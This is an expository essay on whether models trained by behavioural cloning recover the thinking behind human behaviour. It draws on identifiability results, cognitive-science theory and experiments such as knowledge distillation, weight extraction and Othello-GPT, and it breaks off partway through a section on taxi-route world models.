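# Recovering human cognition by training models on human behaviour

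## What it means to recover thinking from records of behaviour

Behavioural cloning trains a machine-learning model to copy a person's behaviour. An engineer records what the person perceived and then did, and trains the model to output the same action in the same situation. Researchers have used the method on driving, flying and crane operation, and psychologists now train similar models on the choices people make in laboratory tasks. A good copy of someone's behaviour is useful whatever goes on inside it, but people disagree about whether it also contains any of the thinking behind the behaviour.

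Driving is the clearest example. A car with a camera behind the windscreen and a sensor on the steering column, logging ten frames a second, records 36,000 pairs of image and steering angle in an hour. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau collected such pairs at Carnegie Mellon University by driving the vehicle himself, and used them to train ALVINN, an early road-following network. At about the same time, the British AI researcher Donald Michie hoped to use such logs to extract the rules behind skills that operators could not put into words.

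Suppose that a network trained on one driver's log predicts her steering to within a degree. While she drove, she judged where the car sat in its lane, looked ahead to the next bend, and remembered that she wanted the second exit. The log holds only input-output data, which are records that pair what a person perceived with what the person then did. The network could therefore have learned about her judgements and plans only through their effect on her steering.

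### How a network learns to steer

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The image enters as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those brightnesses by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on until the last layer gives the steering. The units between the image and the steering are called hidden units. The log gives the correct steering, but nobody specifies what each hidden unit should track. If one comes to track the left lane marking, that is a by-product of training. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, see an advantage in this, because the network can find features that no modeller would have written down, and a drawback,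 because the modeller then has to work out what those features are.

The weights start as random numbers. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the log. Training works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Learning from inputs paired with correct outputs is called supervised learning, and Brown tells his students in *Behavioral Cloning and Interactive Imitation Learning* that its purpose is prediction on new inputs. Engineers therefore keep part of the log out of training as held-out data. A network with a low loss on the training frames and a high loss on the held-out frames has memorised the training frames.

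The product of all this is a policy: a rule, learned or innate, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. The driver has a policy too. The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability that policy π gives to action a in situation s. A driving network from Daniela Rus's group at MIT works in this way, according to MIT News: at each instant it outputs a probability for every possible steering command. Behavioural cloning then looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, or, in the form that programmers use, the policy with the smallest value of

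L(π) = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the N recorded pairs. Teaching slides from the University of Washington gloss the term inside the sum as the probability that the policy takes the expert's action in a state the expert visited.

Three recorded choices are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the only options be left, straight and right, and let a half-trained network give these probabilities to what the driver did:

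| Frame | Driver's action | Probability the network gave it | −log (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 2 | left | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | right | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The average loss is 1.07. A policy that gave each option a probability of one third in every frame would score log 3, or 1.10, so this network is barely better than guessing uniformly. Most of the loss comes from the third frame. If further training raises the probability in that frame from 0.1 to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss falls to 0.48.

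The loss cannot always reach zero. If the driver goes straight seven times in ten and left three times in ten in situations that the network cannot tell apart, the best possible policy outputs 0.7 and 0.3 and has an average loss of 0.61. Her variability sets a noise ceiling, a limit on prediction that no model can beat. For the question of thinking, it matters more that no term in the formula rewards the network for arriving at a probability the way the driver does. The formula contains only situations, actions and the policy's probabilities, so any resemblance to her thinking has to be a side effect.

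### Three claims about a clone

The weakest claim one can make for a clone (the model that behavioural cloning produces) is a behavioural match, meaning that it does what the person does in a stated set of situations. The set must be stated because a clone in use often meets situations that differ from its training data, a difference known as distribution shift. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a clone trained to steer a car in a video game. Its error on held-out frames was close to its error on the training frames, which is the usual sign of successful learning, but it soon drove off the road. The held-out frames came from the human's driving, and when the clone drove, its own small errors took the car to places where the human had seldom been. More human driving does not necessarily fill this gap, because expert drivers do not get into near-collisions to show a network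 how to escape from them, as Waymo (2018) noted of its own recordings.

A stronger claim is that the clone represents the same variables as the person. For the driver, these might include the car's position in the lane and the path she intends to take. Researchers can test for lane position by measuring it independently and checking whether the hidden units' values predict it on new frames. Her intended path is harder to test for because it is a latent variable, meaning an unrecorded quantity that influences behaviour. At a fork in the road, a single camera frame may contain no trace of it. A network that receives only that frame cannot represent her intention, and can at best assign each branch a probability equal to how often she took it. Even if the hidden units do predict lane position, that information may have no effect on the network's steering.

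The strongest claim is a process match, which means that the clone reaches its output through the same intermediate variables and steps as the person. A clone can reproduce a person's recorded behaviour exactly without matching the process. Suppose that a driver keeps to the middle of the lane by comparing her distance to the left marking, L, with her distance to the right marking, R, and steering right in proportion to R − L. If every road in the log has lanes 3.5 metres wide, R always equals 3.5 − L, so the rule "steer right in proportion to 3.5 − 2L" gives exactly her steering in every frame without using the right marking. No amount of data from those roads can distinguish the two rules. On a road with 4.5-metre lanes, the driver stays in the middle, but a clone using the second rule settles half a metre to the left of it.

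So a process match is useful in practice as well as interesting to psychologists. A clone that reproduced the driver's steps in detail would keep behaving like her on roads that neither of them had seen, but one that only matched her behaviour on the logged roads might not.

### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

Cognitive scientists had drawn these distinctions well before anyone trained large networks on human data. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. As summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computational level specifies what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level specifies the physical hardware, such as neurons. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out that these are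 levels of analysis, not of organisation. They are three ways of describing one system, so the neurons are not parts that make up the algorithm.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist and philosopher, used a similar scheme to compare models with people. Dawson (2013) sets out the resulting terms in *Mind Body World*. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the basic operations from which the algorithm is built. Neither kind of equivalence requires the same physical material, because water channels, transistors and nerve cells can all carry out the same logical operation.

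The three claims about clones correspond closely, but not exactly, to Marr's levels and to weak and strong equivalence. A behavioural match on a stated set of roads is less than weak equivalence, which covers every possible input. It is also less than a full answer at Marr's computational level, which includes why the driver steers as she does. Representing the same variables is only half of a match at the algorithmic level, which also covers what the system does with them. A process match supplies the other half, but it still falls short of strong equivalence, because two systems could go through the same steps using different basic operations.

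Two conversation programs show how easily people mistake weak evidence for strong evidence. PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient from the early 1970s, kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust, which shaped its replies. Dawson reports that forty psychiatrists who read interview transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients. ELIZA, the older program, had no such variables. It put fragments of the user's sentence into stock templates, yet some users were hard to convince that it was not human. Nobody could have told from the conversation alone which program had anything inside it that resembled a state of mind.

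Evidence for a process match therefore has to include more than the intended output. Dawson lists intermediate states, the relative time that different problems take, and the pattern of errors. In the classic case, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles. One person spent twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words working out which digits the letters stand for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Newell and Simon turned the transcript into a graph of 238 states of knowledge, including dead ends, and judged their computer model by how closely its graph followed the person's. In the lane example, an eye-tracker might provide similar evidence, because a driver who keeps looking back at the right-hand marking is probably not using the rule that ignores it.

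### The case for optimism

A network with limited capacity may have to learn something like human steps, even though the loss does not reward them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models can store by training them on random data, which has no regularities, so anything a model retained was memorised. Models of the GPT family held about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one adjustable number). When trained on real text, the models memorised until this capacity was full, after which memorisation of particular examples declined and the models began to generalise. The number of bits per parameter varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.78 for a different family of networks trained on random labels, though capacity there also grew roughly linearly with size.

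A rough calculation extends the point to driving. In 2016 the chip company NVIDIA trained a network on 72 hours of driving, according to *Ignition* (2018). At ten frames a second, that is about 2.6 million steering angles. If each angle takes one of 32 values, recording them all takes about 13 million bits. A network with 250,000 parameters could store 0.9 million bits at the higher of the two rates. (Both rates come from other kinds of network, so only the order of magnitude matters.) Successive angles are similar, so the log really contains less than 13 million bits of information, but a network that exploits this similarity has already found a regularity.

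The driver's own thinking is one source of regularities in the data. If her sense of lane position affects a million steering choices, a network that computes lane position once and reuses it needs far fewer parameters than one that treats the million frames separately. This seems to be the best reason to expect clones to represent some of the variables people use, but it is a weaker reason to expect a process match. The shape of roads, the mounting of the camera and the standard width of lanes also produce regularities, and a network that has to economise on parameters will use whichever regularities require the fewest. In the lane example, the simpler rule, which uses one measurement instead of two, is the wrong one. Generalisation as Morris and colleagues define it can't establish a process match either. They define it as information about the true process that generated the data, but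 any such measure would count two different trains of thought as the same process if they gave every action the same probability.

### The case for doubt

Many processes can produce the same behaviour. Dawson says that infinitely many algorithms can compute any one input-output function, and this matters in practice because neural networks are so flexible. Ma and Peters cite the theorem that a large enough network, given enough data, can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. A close fit to human choices is therefore roughly what we should expect from a large network trained on a large dataset, whether or not it works as people do. Large networks can also memorise their data, so the argument from limited capacity doesn't apply to them.

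Pylyshyn (1980) raised the general form of this worry in *Computation and cognition* as a problem of "degrees of freedom". If a modeller can adjust a model after the fact until it fits the observations, a good fit is only weak evidence for the model, and the algorithm and architecture need independent support. The models he had in mind had far fewer adjustable parts than a modern network. Some cognitive scientists go further and doubt that prediction is the right thing to measure. Gary Lupyan of Indiana University told The New York Times (2025) that "the goal is understanding" when asked about Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments.

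People and networks also start learning from different points. Ma and Peters observe that people who walk into a laboratory have already been through evolution and development, so they bring to any new task a brain with a particular structure and expectations formed by the world they grew up in. A network trained from scratch on a driving log starts with random weights, so it can learn a different rule from the same data. An adult knows that lanes vary in width and would be unlikely to adopt a steering rule that holds only at 3.5 metres, but nothing in the log counts against that rule for the network. Ma and Peters describe networks that played Atari video games at or above human level but failed badly when the objects on the screen moved by a few pixels, a change that would not trouble a person who perceives them as objects.

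Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, accept the optimists' premise that human cognition is the causal process that produces the data, but they add that thoughts are latent variables to which models rarely have access. Ma and Peters are more hopeful about learning from behaviour, under certain conditions. They recommend training a network first on tasks like those that shaped human abilities, and they warn against toy tasks because a simple task has more possible solutions than a complicated one. On that view, researchers should learn more about a driver's thinking from a log of city traffic, with cyclists, double-parked vans and lanes of every width, than from the same number of hours on an empty motorway.

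## What inputs and outputs can determine in theory

A log of driving in city traffic rules out more explanations of a driver's steering than a log of driving on an empty motorway, but several explanations will fit even a very varied log. Mathematicians, psychologists and philosophers have worked out which differences between two systems more data would reveal, and which would stay hidden with any amount of data. A property of the driver is identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine it uniquely.

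### Two steering rules that agree on straight roads

Driver A steers by two quantities. One is y, her distance in metres to the left of the lane centre, and the other is ψ, the angle by which her car points to the left of the road's direction. If u is the angle of the front wheels, positive to the left, and all angles are in radians, her rule is

u = −k1·y − k2·ψ

Driver B estimates neither quantity. He watches two points on the lane centre, dn and df metres ahead, and turns the wheels in proportion to the angles θn and θf at which he sees them:

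u = a·θn + b·θf

On a straight road, a point d metres ahead appears at an angle of about −y/d − ψ, because the point lies to the right of a car that sits too far left or points too far left. Putting this into B's rule gives

u = −(a/dn + b/df)·y − (a + b)·ψ

This is A's rule, with k1 = a/dn + b/df and k2 = a + b. If a = 0.2, b = 0.6, dn = 10 and df = 30, then k1 = 0.04 and k2 = 0.8. Suppose the car is half a metre left of centre and points 0.02 radians to the left. Driver A turns the wheels by −0.020 − 0.016 = −0.036. Driver B sees the near point at −0.070 and the far point at −0.037, and turns the wheels by −0.014 − 0.022 = −0.036. As long as the road is straight and the angles are small, we could not distinguish the two drivers even from a thousand hours of driving.

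The two drivers steer differently on a bend. Its curvature κ is one divided by its radius, and over d metres the lane centre curves away by about κd²/2 metres, which adds κd/2 to the angle at which the driver sees a point at that distance. The bend therefore adds (a·dn + b·df)·κ/2, or 10κ, to B's steering and nothing to A's. With a radius of 300 metres, the difference is 0.033 radians, or about 1.9 degrees, which is nearly as large as the correction in the example above. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles needs a wheel angle of only 0.009 radians to follow this bend. Driver A would settle about 0.2 metres to the outside of the lane centre, and driver B about 0.6 metres to the inside.

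A log with bends in it would refute A's rule but would not identify B's, because other rules would also fit the log. The table gives the wheel angle that each of four rules produces when the car is in the middle of the lane and points along it.

| Rule | Straight road | Steady 300 m bend | Straight road, bend starting 15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offset and heading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with 10κ added | 0 | 0.033 | 0 |
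| B: points at 10 m and 30 m | 0 | 0.033 | 0.0075 |
| Points at 8 m and 28.3 m (a = 0.131, b = 0.669) | 0 | 0.033 | 0.0070 |

A driver who estimates the curvature of the road beneath her and adds 10κ to A's rule steers the same as B on every steady bend. They differ only where the curvature changes, because B starts to turn as soon as his far point is on the bend. A driver who watches points at 8 and 28.3 metres is much harder to tell from B. Their rules agree on straight roads and steady bends, and differ by 0.0005 radians at the entry to this bend. If B's steering fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, separating them with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 independent frames of the entry. Psychologists have a quicker method. They hide parts of the road and see whose steering gets worse.

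The informative frames also have to be common enough to affect training. Suppose bends like this one make up 1 per cent of B's log. With the same random variation, the best possible model has a mean squared error of 0.000100, and a clone that had learned A's rule would have an error of 0.000111. An engineer could easily overlook the difference, although the clone would be wrong on every one of those bends. All this assumes that the log records everything B used, but real logs often omit causes of the driver's action.

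### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore published "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", about what an experimenter can learn about a sealed box by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. The box is always in one of a finite number of states. Its current state determines its output, and that state and the next input together determine the next state. Moore proved that no experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind, because after any finite series of inputs, some other machine would have given the same outputs so far but would behave differently later. If someone presses a button a thousand times and a lamp stays dark, the lamp may never light, or the box may contain a counter that lights it on press 1,001.

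An experimenter who knows the machine's maximum size can determine more from its inputs and outputs. If two machines with n states each ever differ in their outputs, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. Moore showed that a finite experiment can identify a machine of limited size, provided that the machine can get from any of its states to any other. Otherwise a single input might permanently confine it to states that never show most of its behaviour. Computer scientists have since found, similarly, that someone who knows a neural network's architecture can sometimes extract its weights from inputs and outputs alone.

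I would be a mistake to take much comfort from this in the case of a person.

There are about 10²³ possible machines with ten states, two inputs and two outputs, and a driver has far more than ten states. Moore's experimenter also chooses the inputs, while an engineer with a driving log has only the inputs that occurred on the road. Even a successful experiment cannot distinguish between machines whose differences never affect their outputs, and two trains of thought might differ in just that way.

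### Changing the representation and the process together

Psychologists met this last difficulty in a dispute about mental images. When people picture a chessboard, they might hold in mind something like a picture, or something like a list of statements about where the pieces stand. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour can't show which they use. A theory of representation predicts almost nothing without a theory of the processes that use the representation, and a change in one theory can offset a change in the other, leaving the predictions the same.

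His proof splits a mind into three operations. E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms one internal representation into another, and D turns the result into a response. A rival theory uses a different encoding, E*. Anderson required that the rival keep every distinction that the original makes, so that a one-to-one map f leads from the original representations to the rival ones, and that a computer could reverse f. The rival's other two operations are then

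T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where the operation on the right comes first. The rival translates its representation back into the original format, does what the original would have done, and translates the result forward again. It gives the same response to every stimulus, and goes through a matching series of steps on the way.

Drivers A and B on a straight road are an example. The map f converts offset and heading into two visual angles, and B's weights compensate exactly for the change. On bends no such map exists, because the same offset and heading correspond to different angles at different curvatures. More data can therefore reveal that two drivers distinguish different things, but not that they represent the same distinctions in different formats.

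Anderson argued that even response times may not show whether people use mental pictures or descriptions. In experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, which seems to favour a mental picture that people rotate. Anderson wrote out such a model, in which a grid of filled and empty squares turns in small steps until it is upright. He then wrote a rival model that describes the letter with a list of statements about its lines and angles, and changes the number for its orientation in equally small steps. He thought slow changes to a number were no more arbitrary than slow rotation. In general, a rival model may have to perform its extra translations very fast to match the original's response times, and he thought too little was known about the brain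 to rule this out.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that a reversible function relates the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Pylyshyn also objected, and Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how the time or effort a person needs varies between problems, the main way to choose between programs that behave alike. Anderson can adjust speeds freely to fit a single task, but has less freedom when the same basic operations have to account for many tasks, because a speed chosen to fit letter rotation also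 changes the prediction of how fast people read maps.

Anderson conceded that simplicity and efficiency could narrow the choice. He pointed to INTERLISP, a programming language whose designers added arrays and strings to its original lists because storing everything as lists made some computations very slow. By analogy, people may well have separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information. But he doubted that such arguments could establish what any of these formats is like, and thought that only decisive physiological data would. He advised psychologists to look for a model that predicts behaviour in many situations and not to mind if other models are equivalent to it. This is sensible for prediction, but it gives up on matching people's mental processes, which is what would make a clone informative about thinking.

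### Block's lookup table

Anderson's rival models do as much processing as the originals, but the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that does hardly any. Its programmers would first list every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the person's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends. The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person, although it only searches a list.

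In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used the machine to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could behave identically, and would still do so if their inputs were different, yet one could be intelligent and the other not. Moore's negative result concerns finite experiments, but Block's point would hold even for someone who had seen every possible output. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes.

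Nobody could build Block's machine, because even a driving version that reads images of just 960 black or white pixels would need a table with about 10²⁸⁹ rows, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument shows that behaviour does not logically guarantee any particular process, but a clone that copes with new images still has to exploit regularities in its data.

### Separating goals from errors

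What an action is depends partly on its mental causes, as does how intelligent it is. Block observes that the same movements might be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on what caused them. Driver B's 0.6 metres could also have different causes. He may want to hold the middle of the lane but steer by a rule that errs on bends, or he may like cutting corners and do it perfectly. Both descriptions predict the same steering on every road.

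In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. Even an observer who knows her policy π completely must still find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. Any reward function can fit π, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever the rewards are. Studying her in more environments can help when the observer knows that she acts optimally, but it does not necessarily help when the planner is unknown.

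The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and showed that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
- She wants to do exactly what π does at each moment, and she always takes the action she wants most.
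- She wants to avoid exactly what π does, and she always takes the action she wants least.

Each pair takes only a few lines of program once π is available. No pair can be much shorter than π, because running the planner on the reward function yields π. They also showed that reversing both the planner and the reward function barely changes the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person who competently pursues her goals from one who competently defeats the opposite goals.

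They conjectured, but did not prove, that the pair we would call reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, and their support for this was mostly qualitative. A reasonable pair has to specify biases in detail, such as how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems smaller for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it entirely, because simplicity would still fail to pick out the reasonable pair if the absurd ones were only as simple as it is.

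People infer each other's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Cognitive science might supply some of these. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict actions from beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from actions. An inverse model needs a forward model. The oldest forward model assumes that people are rational. It is easy to apply to new situations, but Ho and Griffiths note that the assumption is false. A newer one, resource rationality, assumes that people do as well as they can given the time and effort that thinking takes. If that is roughly right, it excludes a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever the driver wanted, and one that always takes the action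 she wants least. It does not exclude the second absurd pair, because a driver who wants to do exactly what π does, and does it, is doing as well as she can. Excluding that pair requires a further assumption about what people are likely to want. The conclusion about the driver's goals then depends on both assumptions as well as on her log.

### What a capable agent must encode

Other theorems show that an agent's behaviour can reveal its knowledge of its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions under a large set of changes to its environment, someone who knows its policy under all these changes can work out which variables in the environment cause which, and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the error grows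 in proportion to the shortfall.

The method looks for the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a driver chooses between a motorway, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, and a back road that always takes 35. She wants the shortest average time, so she should take the back road when the chance of a jam is above one half. An experimenter then tells her that he will cause a jam with probability q and otherwise leave the traffic alone. If jams occur naturally with probability p, the total chance of a jam is q + (1 − q)p. If she switches at q = 0.375, that total must be one half there, so the experimenter can work out that p is 0.2 without asking her.

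The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent wants. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the relevant part of the environment, as the driver's choice of road does not affect the jam. Steering does affect where the car goes next, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treated decisions of that kind. Their agent receives a goal that may consist of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An algorithm that sees only the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

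√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues. For example, the alternatives might be to skid at most r times in a hundred braking attempts or to skid more than r times, and the algorithm finds the r at which the agent's choice changes. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for an outcome with probability 0.1 is about 0.045. For an outcome with probability 0.001 it is about 0.005, five times the probability, so a capable agent can be quite wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step need not have a model. Their main theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption, and *What Capable Agents Must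 Know* (2026) adds theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar procedures. Planning uses a model of the world and a goal to find a policy, while inferring goals starts from a policy and a model of the world. Their algorithm uses a policy and the goals it serves to find the model. With people, the planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, is also unknown, and the positive theorems deal with this by assuming that the agent is good at achieving its goals.

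We learn more about the road than about the driver from this theorem. If a driver and a clone could both carry out almost any long sequence of driving instructions, both policies would encode roughly how the car responds to the wheel and the brakes, and the encoded information would match because both were accurate. It could still take a different form in each policy. "Encode" here means that an algorithm can recover the probabilities from the policy, and it might recover them as easily from a policy based on visual angles as from one based on offset and heading. An ordinary clone also does not meet the theorem's conditions. It learns from a log that does not record the driver's goals, usually takes no goal as an input, and often fails as soon as its own errors lead to situations unlike those in the log.

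## Experiments in which the copied system is already known

Researchers who train a model on a person's driving cannot check directly whether it steers by the same steps as the driver, because they cannot observe those steps in the driver's head. They can avoid this problem by copying a system whose workings they know, such as another neural network, a board game or a simulated solar system. They train a model on the system's outputs and then look inside the model for the variables and steps of the original. Only this design lets them compare what they find with a known answer. Psychologists use the same design when they check that a small network can recover a learning rule from simulated choices.

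The known system in such an experiment is simpler than a brain and its records are cleaner, so a failure to recover it is reason to doubt that training on human behaviour would recover human cognition. A success is weaker evidence about people, because it may depend on advantages that human records lack.

### Networks that copy other networks

Engineers often train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They call this distillation and mostly use it to fit the abilities of a large network into a small one. The training data are richer than a driving log, which records only the steering angle the driver chose. For each image, the data include the teacher's probability for every possible label.

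In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave some students the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could have copied its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. With a small network that recognised handwritten digits, and given enough training images, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on more than 99 per cent of new images. With ResNet-56, a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, the match stayed below 80 per cent even with the largest training set.

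Much of that match had little to do with the particular teacher. Two accurate networks give the same correct answer to many photographs, so Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a different teacher. These students often matched the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. A model trained to copy a driver needs the same control. It will predict most of another competent driver's steering, so the only evidence that it has learned anything particular to its own driver is how much better it predicts her steering than the other driver's.

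The students often failed to match their teachers even on the training images, so too little data cannot have been the whole problem. A smaller network, ResNet-20, gave its teacher's top answer on 79 per cent of those images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was a quarter or less, training settled on a poor copy. When it was 37.5 per cent, the match rose to nearly 100 per cent. Starting students from the teacher's own initial weights did not improve the match, although their hidden units behaved slightly more like the teacher's.

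Training is therefore an obstacle separate from identifiability, because it can stop at a mediocre copy even when a perfect one exists. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that the match always fell short of 100 per cent. A closer copy is not necessarily a better network. Some of Stanton's students were more accurate than their teachers, while a perfect copy would be only as accurate as its teacher. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between how closely students matched their teachers and how well they performed.

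### Working out a network's weights

Researchers can make a much better copy if they choose the inputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher and worked them out from its responses. They recovered a digit-recognising network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output was within 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003) of the original's on every input.

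In the networks they studied, the hidden units turn negative sums into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one unit switches on. How sharply the output bends there depends on the weights into and out of that unit.

The copy's weights can still differ from the original's in harmless ways. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, and so does doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. Apart from such changes, the copy has the same variables as the original and goes through the same steps, which makes it a process match. Anderson's rival theories, which add translations between formats, do not arise here because the architecture is fixed in advance.

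Carlini and colleagues list the conditions that made this possible:

- They knew the architecture, including the number of layers and the number of units in each.
- They could present any input, including images that resemble no digit.
- They received the network's full numerical output, computed to 64-bit precision.
- Every hidden unit was of the type described above.

A driving log meets none of these conditions. Nobody has a wiring diagram of the driver's brain, the road supplies the inputs, and her steering varies from one occasion to the next. If her steering angle had a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, measuring its average to within 2⁻²⁵ radians would take about 110 billion repetitions of the same instant, or more than 350 years at ten a second.

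Cryptographers are relaxing some of the conditions for copying artificial networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the architecture be known, and other researchers have studied networks that output only a label. These methods still require chosen inputs and a network whose outputs are consistent.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

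In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. The training data were lists of squares with no board, colours or rules, so the state of the board was a latent variable.

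After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then looked for the board by training small models, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the network's hidden units. One could look for lane position in a driving network in much the same way. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But these probes had hidden units of their own, so perhaps they were working out the board themselves from a record of the moves, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)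 also raises.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used what the probes found. They altered the hidden units until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) added further support by showing that a probe that only adds up weighted activity can read the board, provided that it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) puts the accuracy of such a probe at 0.99. It compares this with the accuracy a probe could achieve from a board on which no disc ever changed colour, and finds that the simple probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Similar results hold for other networks.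 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports up to 99 per cent accuracy for seven language models trained on the game.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "black" and "mine", so the choice between them is the kind of difference that Anderson thought behaviour could not settle. Researchers got evidence about it because they had access to the hidden units.

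The evidence for a process match is much weaker. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The first step looks quite different in detail from what a person would do, although the two-step outline is similar. Researchers who traced it found many local rules. For example, one hidden unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs, and it pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers correct the result. An ordinary Othello program applies one rule for changing colours everywhere. A person following a game also updates the board after each move, whereas Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to reconstruct up to 59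 moves. The researchers could not exclude a compact general rule somewhere in the network, but they thought a collection of local rules more likely.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks against a known street map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them. They wrote each route as a sequence of compass directions and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering. All of them predicted a legal turn nearly every time. The first also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

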